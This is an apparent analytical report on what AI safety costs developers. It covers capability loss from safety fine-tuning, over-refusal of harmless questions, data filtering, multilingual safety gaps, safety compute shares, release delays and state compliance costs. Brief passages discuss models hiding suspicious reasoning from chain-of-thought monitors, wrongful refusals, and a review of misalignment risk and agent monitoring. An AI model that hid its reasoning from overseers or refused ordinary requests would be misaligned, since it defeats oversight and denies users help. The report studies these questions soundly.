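*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and learns from their scores. A grader rewards reasoning that checks whether the request is harmful, harmless content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and refusals that include useful advice. The same training run also rewards correct answers to maths, coding and general questions. The method uses projection only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict.

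The table gives average scores on reasoning and general tests. Each study used its own tests, and Xie and colleagues replaced one of their tests for the larger model, so the remaining losses are only roughly comparable.

| Study and repair | Model size | Original | Ordinary safety training | Repaired | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, rewritten DirectRefusal | 7B | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 9.1 |
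| Same, rewritten R1-ACT | 7B | 57.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 | 15.5 |
| Same, rewritten STAR-1 | 7B | 57.8 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 13.7 |
| Same, rewritten DirectRefusal | 32B | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 | 8.3 |
| Sun and colleagues, joint rewards and projection | 1.5B | 45.9 | 43.5 | 47.4 | none |
| Same | 7B | 65.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 | 0.7 |
| Same | 14B | 73.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 | none |

Sun and colleagues use "ordinary" to mean fine-tuning on STAR-1. They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. Their claim to have effectively eliminated the safety tax is too strong, because the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, although its average barely changed. The mathematical guarantee also covers only the first-order effect of each step, so smaller errors can build up over many steps.

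When the researchers left out projection, the maths score fell only from 93.1% to 90.6% and the coding score from 33.7% to 32.5%. These losses are much smaller than those Huang and colleagues measured, so the choice of model or the reinforcement learning probably mattered more than projection.

Results for STAR-1 also suggest that the capability cost depends on the model. Fine-tuning on this safety dataset lowered the score of Xie and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH500 maths test by 27.1 points, from 81.4% to 54.3%, but lowered that of Sun and colleagues' model of the same size by only 2.4 points, from 92.8% to 90.4%. Any cost given for STAR-1 on a cost curve should therefore be listed with the model and training settings used.

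### Refusals that reasoning tests miss

Xie and colleagues also tested for over-refusal using harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, because nothing in a maths problem sounds dangerous enough to reveal it. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused none of these questions, but it refused about half after ordinary training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1.

The first few training examples produce most of the safety gain and most of the refusals of harmless questions. Ten DirectRefusal examples raised the average safety score from 38.3% to 89.3%, and the other 990 added only 10.2 points. The model refused 48% of the harmless questions after ten examples and 50% after all 1,000, so a developer that stopped early to save money would barely reduce these refusals.

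The composition of the data made more difference. Training on the full R1-ACT dataset, which teaches the model to recognise harmless requests as well as harmful ones, made it refuse 19% of the harmless questions. Training on ten harmful examples from the same dataset made it refuse 56%.

SAVeR² did not solve the problem of wrongful refusals either. The original model refused 4.7% of requests across three sets of harmless questions, and the first version of the method raised this to 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced the rate to 22.3% but raised unsafe answers on two harmful-question tests from 1.0% to 4.0%. These refusals come from the model itself rather than a separate classifier, so a developer can't remove them by changing a threshold.

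### Acting earlier, during pre-training

Developers can also filter the training data, which intervenes before the model has acquired the skills that safety training might damage. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They kept about 92% of documents after checking them only against a word list. They could then discard the rest or use a small classifier to choose which of those to keep. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

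The filtering overhead was larger when measured in chip time. Filtering occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. *Alignment Pretraining*, which reused one of these models, puts a full training run at about 20,000 chip-hours. Filtering therefore used about 14% as much chip time as training. The share is presumably this high because matching words leaves the chips mostly idle.

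A developer needs to filter a dataset only once and can then train any number of models on it. Like the classifiers that guard Claude, the filter's classifier adds a smaller percentage to the computation for a larger model. It takes 0.83% of the computation for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but would take about 0.08% for a model ten times larger trained on the same text.

Filtering protects models against retraining in a way that refusals can't. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what earlier methods withstood. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and no defence in the study withstood both retraining and supplied information together. O'Brien warns that filtering alone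 is insufficient for open-weight models and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

A developer that keeps its weights private can use the same weakness to reduce the loss of capability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model read the missing material from a database when it answers trusted users. This would restore much of the lost usefulness for a vetted virologist but not for other users.

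Anthropic tested filtering on its own models in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge shrank by 33%, and it kept its useful abilities. For example, if guessing scores 25% and the unfiltered model scores 55%, the filtered model would score 45%, which is still 20 points above guessing.

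Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, though they tested only small ones. Filtering may still have a limit. In discussing its own experimental method for controlling access to dual-use knowledge, Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate cleanly.

*Alignment Pretraining* adds training text instead of removing it. The researchers generated millions of documents in which AI systems face a tempting harmful choice and behave well, and made these about 1% of the training text. They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action on each test question. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on topics that the new documents did not cover. Ordinary post-training did not erase the difference.

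The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. A shorter version adds the documents only at the end, in a billion tokens of training after the first 550 billion or so. If compute scales with the amount of text, this takes about 36 of the 20,000 chip-hours. After post-training, the shorter version made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the full version, and averaged 47% on the capability tests. The full version's 2-point improvement in alignment therefore came with a capability score about 2 points lower and required roughly ten times as many generated documents.

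The researchers call this a minimal tax, but the average hides the cheaper version's drop from 53% to 47% on a broad knowledge test. They could also afford only one training run per version, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The safety gain is uncertain too, because choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

### The price of readable reasoning

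A developer can monitor a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought, as long as the text shows what the model is doing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility, whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A model can fail on legibility by reasoning in a private code, or on coverage by leaving steps out.

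Keeping a model's reasoning readable lowers its capability if it would perform better with unreadable shortcuts, and raises compute costs if the readable version needs more text. In an invented example, a large model solves a task with 500 tokens of terse reasoning, and a smaller one solves it equally well with 2,000 tokens that spell out every step. If each token from the smaller model costs a third as much, the readable option costs 33% more. A real estimate would have to compare models of equal ability, or it would mix the effect of readability with the effect of using a weaker model.

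Safety training can also affect how readable a model's reasoning is. DirectRefusal teaches the model to write a short stock thought, which is legible but reveals almost nothing. SAVeR² rewards reasoning that identifies harmful requests, and the share of answers that correctly identified them rose from 25% to 78% on its 7-billion-parameter model. But a model can earn the same reward by leaving the suspicious part of its reasoning unwritten. The safety score would then rise while the written text covered less of the model's reasoning, so a developer should measure readability before and after this kind of training.

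### Unequal costs across languages

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether safety training makes answers less helpful in some languages than in others. They compared each of four open models with a copy edited to remove its tendency to refuse. Both versions answered harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), in English and five other languages. A judge model chose the more helpful answer. The "safety cost" is how often the judge preferred the edited copy, where 50% means the two versions were equally helpful.

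The table shows how many points higher this cost was, on average, in the other five languages than in English.

| Model | Gap from English | Gap for answers of similar length | Gap on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 | +6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 | not reported |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 | not reported |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that speakers of other languages consistently lose more from safety training, but only two of the four models clearly show this. The evidence for those two is fairly strong. The gap remains when the answers are of similar length and mostly disappears on ordinary questions, which suggests that it comes from the safety training and not from weaker language skills. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese also largely agreed with the judge.

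Refusals explain only part of the gap. On the hardest questions, Gemma refused 22% of the time in English and 53% in Vietnamese. On the easier sets, the gap often appeared even when both versions answered, because the released model's answer contained less practical detail.

The study is better evidence that the safety cost differs between languages than that there is an absolute loss in any of them. Gemma's safety cost was 17.5% in English and 38.6% in Thai, so the judge usually preferred the released model in both languages. Removing the refusals may have damaged the edited copy, which averaged 62.2% on general multilingual tests, compared with 66.0% for the released model.

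The researchers attribute Qwen3's smaller capability loss outside English to its safety training not taking effect in other languages. Their figures give this explanation limited support. The released Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of jailbreak prompts in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages, and only Korean was clearly worse than English.

To check the method, Yoon and colleagues trained two otherwise identical versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with English safety data and the other with ordinary instructions. The safety cost was higher in English (57.9%) than in four other languages (41.6% on average), as it was in the released Qwen3. This comparison is cleaner because it doesn't depend on editing a finished model, but it doesn't test the opposite pattern in Gemma.

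As with Anthropic's biology filter, the cost to a developer depends on its customers. Based on Gemma's figures, a company whose borderline questions are 90% English would have an average safety cost of about 19%. If 30% were English, the cost would be about 31%.

### Do these losses apply to frontier developers?

The largest losses come from a procedure that a frontier developer has little reason to use. Huang and colleagues trained finished reasoning models only on safety examples, which they describe as a simplified version of real practice. DeepSeek's account of R1, which they cite, describes a final stage meant to improve harmlessness and reasoning at the same time. Frontier developers can also generate safety examples with the model they are training, which deals with the mismatch in style that Xie and colleagues identified.

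Model size alone doesn't predict the capability loss from safety training. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 71 points on MATH500 after ordinary safety training, while the 32-billion-parameter model lost only 18. On GPQA, the smaller model lost 14 points and the larger one lost 25. After the repair, the larger model was still 13 points below its original GPQA score, while the smaller one was only 2 points below. Extrapolating from either test to a frontier model would be a guess. The 671-billion-parameter result is the closest in scale and shows a small loss of 1.3 points, but it covers one knowledge test and no coding or long tasks.

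A measured loss is best read as an upper limit on the necessary loss. With DirectRefusal, one model lost 39 points under ordinary training and 9 when the examples were rewritten, so at least 30 of the 39 points were due to the training method. The low-rank result suggests that the remaining 9 may be avoidable too. No such experiment can prove that a loss is necessary, because someone may later find a training method that avoids it.

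Even perfect safety training would leave models less useful to some honest users. If 100 people send the same question about a toxin and one of them is a poisoner, the model receives identical words from all of them. Refusing stops the poisoner but also leaves 99 honest users without an answer, and no training method can separate them without more information about who is asking. Filtering has a similar limit, since a model trained without data on dangerous viruses can't help a virologist unless someone supplies the missing information.

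A developer's cost curve should include avoidable capability losses if the developer doesn't know how to avoid them. A small company that fine-tunes an open model on a public refusal dataset could lose 30 points of reasoning performance in ten minutes of fine-tuning. A frontier developer might lose only a point or two, but only after paying researchers to build better data and test several versions of the model.

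## What developers report spending on safety in compute, staff and delay

AI developers publish very little about what they spend on safety. Anthropic has given the most direct figure, estimating that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week in July 2026. OpenAI promised a larger share in 2023 and apparently did not deliver it. Outsiders otherwise have to infer spending from financial accounts, staff moves and postponed models.

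### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents on the company's systems, and how the company allocates compute. The compute measurement produced the estimate that safety work used 6% of AI research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that this estimate covers 13–20 July and that AI-driven research took about 12% in the same week. The two shares may overlap, because an AI agent can do safety research.

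The 6% is a share of research compute, so it would normally exclude the classifiers that screen customers' requests. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates how much this matters with an invented breakdown, part of its proposal for audited disclosures. In this example, capability research takes 64% of a company's total compute, other research 4% and safeguard classifiers another 4%. The other research is then 5.9% of research compute (4 out of 68), close to Anthropic's figure. Adding the classifiers to the other research gives 8% of total compute. If all of the other research is safety work, the company could truthfully report its safety share as 4%, 6% or 8%.

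The definition of safety work can change the figure even more. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Training on human feedback, which made InstructGPT both safer and more useful, would count as capability research. If 6 of every 100 units of research compute go to pure safety work and 10 to work that serves both purposes, the safety share is 6% under this rule and 16% if work that serves both purposes counts as safety. Any law that set a minimum safety share would have to choose between the two definitions.

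A compute share can also understate the effort that people put in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. This is compatible with the 6% compute share. Suppose a company has 200 safety researchers and 800 capability researchers, and each capability researcher uses four times as much compute as a safety researcher. Safety then has 20% of the researchers and 5.9% of the compute.

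A single week may also be unrepresentative. If research normally uses 100 units of compute a week and safety work uses 6 of them, a training run that adds 50 units lowers the safety share from 6% to 4%, even though safety work still uses 6 units. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. It still considers compute useful to track because it is one of the easiest research inputs to verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

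### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded because the words "up to that point" limited it to a fifth of the original supply. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its supply every year. Over four years it has 100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units. A fifth of the original supply is 20 units a year, or 80 over four years, which is 2% of the total.

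OpenAI's Superalignment team seems not to have received the compute it was promised. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month and moved its remaining members to other teams. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received the promised 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later told Fortune that the staff focused on the long-term risks of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI had other people working on safety, so these accounts don't show its total safety spending.

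Anthropic published its methods so that other companies could measure the same things. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers do not seem to have published a comparable share. Their spending could be higher or lower than Anthropic's, so developers cannot yet be ranked by safety spending. Even if a second company published a figure, it would be hard to use unless that company separated safety research from capability research in the same way as Anthropic.

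### What financial accounts can show

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company sold shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This legally allows Anthropic to accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but does not specify how much lower. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the risks listed for investors include "existential risk to humanity".

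*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The company had $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion of compute commitments. A safety measure that costs $100 million a year would take about 0.15% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but 10% of the revenue of a developer that brings in $1 billion a year.

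Safety spending is hard to identify in a company's accounts because accountants usually group costs by function. A safety researcher's pay is recorded under research and development, along with the pay of people who make models more capable. Chips that run a classifier are counted in the cost of serving customers, and lawyers who work on a safety framework are counted under administration. Sales lost to a delay or an over-cautious filter don't appear as an expense. To calculate the total, a company would have to tag each safety cost when it occurs.

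Revenue figures can at least show how much a small commercial effect is worth. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing for the company. Possible reasons include weaker models, strong competition from OpenAI, seasonal demand and Anthropic's rule, described earlier, of keeping customers' data to detect misuse. Growth of 45% implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, so each percentage point of growth was worth about $116 million. If the data rule lowered growth by one point, it cost Anthropic that much revenue that quarter, probably far more than storing the data did. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the rule lowered growth, or whether it did at all.

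Mowshowitz also concludes that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the company would slow its research only if the whole industry did so. The filing was written to sell shares, so it is weak evidence on either point. A month later, Anthropic postponed its next model without waiting for its rivals.

### Delay, restriction and withdrawal

Three events in 2026 interrupted Anthropic's plans in different ways.

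| Event | Length | Immediate effect on sales | Effect on technical lead | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, from April | About two months until a similar model went on general sale | Lost sales outside the selected organisations | Probably small, if Anthropic could use the model itself | Anthropic |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | 19 days | Lost sales of both models | Probably small | US government |
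| Postponed pre-training of the next model, from November | At least six weeks | None | Up to the length of the delay | Anthropic |

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their software. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Amodei lists this delay among the safety decisions that were very costly to the company. He also lists Anthropic's strong biological safeguards, its support for a Californian AI safety law and its refusal to sell to companies based in China.

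Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Their cost again depends on the baseline. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve Mythos Preview to everyone, for example, a full launch in April would have earned little more than the restricted one. If it had plenty of chips, the restriction cost it two months of sales to customers outside the restricted launch.

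The benefit of a restricted release is just as hard to isolate. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Public Benefit Report that security teams using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. That total is for Claude in general, and some of the flaws would have come to light without a restricted release.

The cost of the government's withdrawal order is easier to estimate because the order had clear start and end dates. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was about $127 million a day. If the two models would have raised that by 10%, the 19-day withdrawal cost the company about $240 million in sales. At the following quarter's 11% margin, the lost profit would be about $27 million. But that margin is an average, and if Anthropic had already paid for the chips and they sat idle, nearly all of the $240 million would have been lost profit.

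Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. He said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, which was meant to hold the company to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the size of AI's risks as something developers can change through how they build it.

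No current product was affected, so Anthropic would lose sales only if its next model arrives later. If that model would raise revenue by 20% from the third-quarter rate of about $1.3 billion a week, a six-week delay would reduce revenue by about $1.6 billion. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic makes up time in post-training or testing, or uses the idle chips to serve customers.

The loss of lead may matter more to the company. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the top US developers usually stay within a few months of one another and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over a US rival, but only 12–23% of a 6–12 month lead over a Chinese one. A company that is already behind has no lead to lose, though it may lose customers who would have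 switched to its new model.

A week of delay also means more lost progress when research is faster. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay would lose about as much progress as a twelve-week delay a year earlier. This overstates what Anthropic gave up, because the company postponed one training run and could continue improving its existing models.

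Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If their pay stayed the same, the move added nothing to the wage bill, but Anthropic gave up the capability work they would have done.

If Anthropic's managers expected the delay to cost $200 million and chose it anyway, they presumably valued its combined benefits at $200 million or more. Those benefits may include a better reputation with customers, staff and regulators, so the managers may have valued the safety improvement alone at less.

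### Weight security and outside testing

Amodei named protecting model weights and improving alignment as two of the main reasons for the six-week delay. Some of the delay is therefore due to weight security, but there is no obvious way to divide it between the two. If both projects take six weeks and run side by side, cancelling only one would not make the training run start any sooner.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known scale for weight security. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. The lowest should stop amateurs with budgets of up to about $1,000, and the highest should stop the most capable states, which might spend up to $1 billion on an operation. These are the attackers' budgets, and a developer's cost of defending against them could be much higher or lower. RAND's levels could therefore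 mark the amount of protection on a cost curve, but the cost figures would have to come from another source.

Much of the cost would come from slower work. If security checks take 15 minutes out of each researcher's eight-hour day, a company with 1,000 researchers loses the work of about 31 of them. Safeguards on AI agents inside the company can also slow work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated reviews of agents' past actions, reviews of code changes, closed-off test environments and classifiers that can block an action. A review after the fact mainly uses compute and reviewers' time, whereas blocking a legitimate action also interrupts someone's project.

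Outside testing can appear to cost a developer almost nothing. METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens. For its assessment of Anthropic's research speed, METR interviewed employees and used internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks. In a hypothetical evaluation, 2 billion output tokens at Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million would be worth $80,000, and ten hours of help from each of 20 employees at $150 an hour would add $30,000. Donors pay the evaluators' salaries, so the total cost to society is higher than the cost to the developer.

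Testing would cost far more if a company had to hold back a finished model until the testers were done. At the hypothetical profit of $50 million a month used earlier, a two-week wait would cost up to about $23 million, around 200 times as much as the tokens and staff time. Giving testers early access could therefore save far more than making the tests cheaper.

Companies also worry about what outsiders might reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. Detailed figures on compute and staff would probably raise the same concern, which makes it harder to get the data needed to compare developers' costs.

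### Why a spending share is an average

Estimating a cost curve requires the cost of one more unit of risk reduction. A spending share reflects only how much a company spends on safety in total, and it can be high when that marginal cost is low, or low when it is high.

Suppose companies A and B each have a risk score of 100 without safety spending. Every $100 million spent halves the risk at A, while B needs $300 million to halve its own. If S is spending in millions of dollars and h is the amount that halves the risk, the remaining risk is

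R = 100 × 2^(−S/h)

Both companies have the same research budget and spend $300 million of it on safety.

| Company | Remaining risk | Risk removed | Average cost per point | Cost of the next point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (h = 100) | 12.5 | 87.5 | $3.4 million | $12.0 million |
| B (h = 300) | 50 | 50 | $6.0 million | $8.7 million |

Both companies would report the same share of spending on safety. A has paid less per point so far, an average of $3.4 million against B's $6.0 million, but the next point is cheaper at B, where there is more risk left to remove. A regulator who wanted the largest reduction from another $10 million, and valued a point equally at either company, should spend it at B. The regulator couldn't tell this from the budget shares, which are the same, and would wrongly choose A based on average costs.

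Estimating a marginal cost requires a change in spending and the resulting change in risk. Anthropic's move of more than 100 employees to safety work is one such change in spending. If the company repeated its compute measurement and outside evaluators tested its safeguards before and after the move, comparing the results could produce a rough estimate. The estimate would still have to account for new models, because a more capable model could raise the risk while the new safety staff reduced it.

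### Low risk and limited abatement

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows why a low level of risk is poor evidence that safety spending is working. Anthropic's August report had rated as "low" the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and did not trust Anthropic's methods to detect a higher risk.

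Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and blocking would probably stop much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. If such severe misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. METR bases its judgement mostly on the claim that the models lack strong hidden capabilities, which safety spending does little to bring about.

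The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it gives an expert opinion about the evidence and doesn't measure how much risk each safeguard removed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions. Based on evidence withheld from the public version, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

How much risk safeguards remove depends on how much there would be without them, so the value of the same safeguards can change quickly. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on safeguards that halve the risk of catastrophe. With a weak model, the risk without safeguards is 0.2%, so they remove 0.1 percentage points, at a cost of $1 billion per point. With a stronger model, the risk without safeguards is 4%. If they still halve it, they remove 2 points, at $50 million per point. The safeguards are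 now twenty times more cost-effective, but the remaining risk has risen from 0.1% to 2%.

Anthropic's own risk rating rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rise doesn't mean the company's safety work failed, because the risk might have risen further without it.

The same article describes a more direct example of a developer paying for a safeguard without getting its full protection. Anthropic first released models with its bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. The lost protection may have been small, since contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers and most had no interest in weapons. But because Anthropic had already paid to develop the classifiers, extending them to these chats would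 have needed just some extra compute and engineering time, and may have been one of its cheapest available safety improvements.

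## Official and outside estimates of the cost of complying with AI safety laws

Governments usually estimate what a law will cost companies by counting hours of work. An analyst lists the duties in the law, estimates how long each will take, and multiplies by an hourly wage and by the number of companies. If duty i takes hᵢ hours at wage wᵢ and N companies must comply, the total is

cost = N × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

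California multiplied hours of work by an hourly wage to estimate the cost of a rule that makes businesses assess the risks of how they handle personal data (Rinehart 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). After talking to people in industry, the state's economists estimated that each business would need 120 hours in the first year, which comes to $6,768 at $56.40 an hour. The wage is a simple average of the rates for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). If lawyers did two-thirds of the work and the other two groups split the rest equally, the average wage and the total cost would both be 39% higher.

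The economists didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under California's privacy law would need an assessment, so they estimated the first-year cost if a quarter, half or all of them did. They averaged the three results, $89 million, $177 million and $354 million, to get $207 million. They assumed each later year would cost 15–30% of that amount.

### The duties in California and New York

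California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both apply to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The table is based on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the version that passed, and the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act.

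| Duty | Who must comply | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it yearly | Large developers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | All; large ones add their risk assessments | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
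| Run an anonymous channel for worried staff | Large developers | Yes | No |
| Register, and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large developers | No | Yes |

Both laws changed a lot before they were final, so an estimate based on an early draft can be badly wrong. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes a June 2025 version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban, which is not in the current act, could have prevented a company from releasing a finished model. Governor Hochul objected that the first text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Vague duties also make it hard to estimate how many hours compliance would take. Hochul signed the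 final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### Only the new work counts

Many large developers already publish safety frameworks, as well as system cards that describe a new model's tests and risks. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) and SB 53 both let a developer meet the reporting duty through a system card. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes supporters of the bill, who called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". New York's legislature found that the major developers had made frameworks standard practice, but that some companies' disclosures were inconsistent or incomplete.

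The example below uses invented hours for two large developers that must comply with both laws. Company A already publishes a framework and system cards, while company B publishes neither.

| Duty, first year | New hours at A | New hours at B |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | 200 | 2,000 |
| Four release reports | 100 | 1,600 |
| Summaries of internal risks | 400 | 400 |
| Incident reporting | 200 | 300 |
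| Channel for staff | 200 | 300 |
| New York registration | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **1,150** | **4,650** |
| **Cost at $150 an hour** | **$172,500** | **$697,500** |

An analyst who ignored voluntary practice would charge both companies $697,500 and overstate A's marginal cost fourfold. The laws also achieve less at A.

These hours cover writing about safety work but not the work itself. SB 53 sets no technical standard and leaves each developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risks. B could promise expensive tests and safeguards or very modest ones, so it largely decides what the law will cost.

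Both states can then fine a developer that breaks its own framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, favours mandated transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Keeping those commitments can add costs even at A. If A spends $10 million a year on a safeguard and would otherwise have a one-in-five chance of dropping it, a law that makes A keep it has an expected cost of $2 million a year, far more than the paperwork. However, A could amend its framework if it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

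### When several states pass similar laws

Complying with a second law costs much less than complying with the first if one document satisfies both. Under the invented figures, a company that already complies with SB 53 would need only about 50 more hours for New York's registration, plus the cost of reporting incidents faster. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and requirements in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical, so adding up separate estimates for the three states would count much of the same work three times.

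Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, adds one large cost by requiring a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An audit that took 2,000 hours of auditors' time at $300 an hour and 1,000 hours of staff time at $150 an hour would cost $750,000, more than all of B's other duties combined. California's legislature removed a similar requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

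### What California's fiscal analysts counted

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), a legislative fiscal analysis, estimates only the state's own costs, not what companies will pay. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, would cost another $2.5 million, but it has little to do with developers' safety duties.

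Those figures are for the July 2025 draft, under which the attorney general would receive incident reports and audit summaries. By September the legislature had removed the audits and redirected incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, but the Senate's floor analysis repeated the figures.

California pays for enforcement from its general fund, while New York divides its costs among large developers. If New York's office also cost $2 million a year and eight companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $250,000, which is more than the cost of A's new paperwork. The cost to society is the same either way, but a developer's cost curve would include it only under New York's arrangement.

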